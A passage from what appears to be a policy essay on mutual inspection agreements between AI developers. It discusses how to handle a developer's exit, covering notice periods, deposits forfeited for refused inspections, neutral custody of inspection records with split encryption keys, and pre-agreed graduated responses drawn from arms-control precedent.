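AI developers could still copy the outside benefit. A government could accept mutual inspection in place of some of its own audits, or insurers could charge participants less. A company that left would then lose a benefit that did not depend solely on its rivals. But the benefit should depend on admitting inspectors, because companies might otherwise remain members and stop cooperating.

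### When an AI company ends access

Developers can already end each other's access much faster than a country can leave a treaty. When Anthropic ended OpenAI's special access to Claude in 2025, in the dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, OpenAI had no equivalent of Article VIII or Article XV to rely on.

A company needs to be able to stop customers from misusing its product. But if a rival's safety testers and programmers depend on the same access, a commercial dispute can end an inspection. An agreement could give the testers separate accounts, which the company could close only for misuse during testing. The company would have to explain any closure to all participants within seven days and let a neutral tester finish the work.

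Voluntary pledges are even easier to abandon. The White House Accord, for example, has no penalty for missing a deadline. But companies can put money at stake more easily than governments can. Each developer could deposit a large sum with a bank and lose part of it for refusing an inspection, unless a panel the developers had chosen in advance accepted its reason. Courts would be more likely to enforce a contract to allow access than one to slow development, because competition law could make the second illegal.

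### What a departing developer keeps

Suppose developer D spends a year inspecting A, the leading developer, and then withdraws from the regime. The test scores D collected would lose their value fairly quickly, because A would soon replace the models they described. Knowledge of those models' weaknesses could stay useful longer, since new models may inherit them. D's staff might also remember a training method that saves computing power, and D could use it for years.

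The developers can reduce the harm from weaknesses by requiring inspectors to report each one they find to the host immediately. A would then have a chance to fix it before D left. Nothing similar works for a training method, because A can't make it less useful to D without giving it up.

D might even join in order to learn from A, and then leave. Whether that pays depends partly on how long D expects the agreement to last. If D thinks it has a probability *p* of surviving each quarter, the expected number of further quarters is

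*p* / (1 − *p*)

If the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving each quarter, D can expect nine more quarters of benefits. If a political crisis reduces that chance to 50%, D can expect only one. A secret worth as much as the benefits from three such quarters would not have tempted D to leave before the crisis, but it would afterward. An agreement can therefore become more likely to collapse because its members expect it to.

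This is a good reason to expand access gradually. In the first year, developers could test one another's released models and exchange chip records. They could add unreleased models in the second year if the first went well. At every stage, each developer should be able to bear the loss if a rival left the next day with everything it had learned.

### Exit terms

| Term | What it would do | Could rivals check it? |
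|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Keep limits and inspections in place for a fixed time after a developer decides to leave | Yes, if inspections continue |
| Deletion duty | Require the departing developer to erase its rivals' data | Only on particular machines |
| Third-party custody | Keep sensitive records with a neutral body from the start | Mostly, through a log of who opened each file |
| Graduated responses | Allow a small, temporary loss of rights after a refusal | Yes, because everyone can see whether a visit took place |

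#### Notice

A six-month notice period is long for AI, but a shorter one might let a developer leave and finish a forbidden training run before its rivals could respond. A notice period of about four months would cover the 116-day run on 10,000 H100 chips described earlier. A developer with more chips could finish sooner, so the limits would have to stay in force until the notice period ends.

A notice period is only useful if inspections continue during it. In late 2020, before it gave notice, Russia stopped its own flights and introduced quarantine rules that, Graef writes, essentially ruled out timely visits by foreign teams. An AI agreement could immediately free the other developers from their limits if a departing company refused an inspection during its notice period. This would discourage the company from refusing, but it could also start a race sooner, so the others should first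 have to give the company a few days to allow the inspection.

#### Deletion and custody

A deletion duty would be the weakest of the four. The random-data check works on one machine at a time, and nobody could apply it to every drive a company owns, or to its employees' memories. Erasing the inspection records could also destroy evidence, which would help D if it left just as C began to suspect it of cheating.

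Third-party custody avoids some of these problems. The custodian would hold the transcripts and logs, and inspectors would read them in a supervised room without making copies. When D left, it would lose access, but the records would survive for any later dispute. The custodian's log would show which files D had opened, so A would know what D had probably learned. But a hacker who broke into the custodian's computers could steal every member's secrets. The custodian should therefore keep only what the members might need to prove a violation, and only for a fixed period.

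American and Chinese developers would struggle to choose a custodian they both trusted. They could instead encrypt each record so that opening it required a key from each side, but either side could then block an investigation by withholding its key. To prevent that, they might give a third key to a neutral country and allow any two of the three keys to open the record.

#### Graduated responses

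Matching restrictions tend to grow when each side judges for itself what counts as a match. Suppose each response is 20% more severe than the one before, because the injured side wants to be sure it has done enough. After ten responses, the latest restriction would be about six times as severe as the first (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even if nobody had meant to escalate.

The developers could write down in advance the permitted response to a refusal. If B refused one of A's visits without an accepted reason, A could refuse one of B's visits but could not restrict anything else. Both would get their visits back once B admitted A's inspectors. B might lose part of its deposit after a second refusal, and all the members could be required to meet within a week of a third. Under such a rule, the United States could have shortened a Russian flight over Alaska after Russia shortened a flight over Kaliningrad,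 but it could not also have withdrawn the Russian crews' overnight lodging.

A company with something serious to hide might still accept the penalty, so repeated refusals should eventually have a larger consequence. The other developers could treat the company as if it had broken its limit and suspend their own promises toward it. They would need to prove only that it had repeatedly kept the inspectors out, not what it was hiding.
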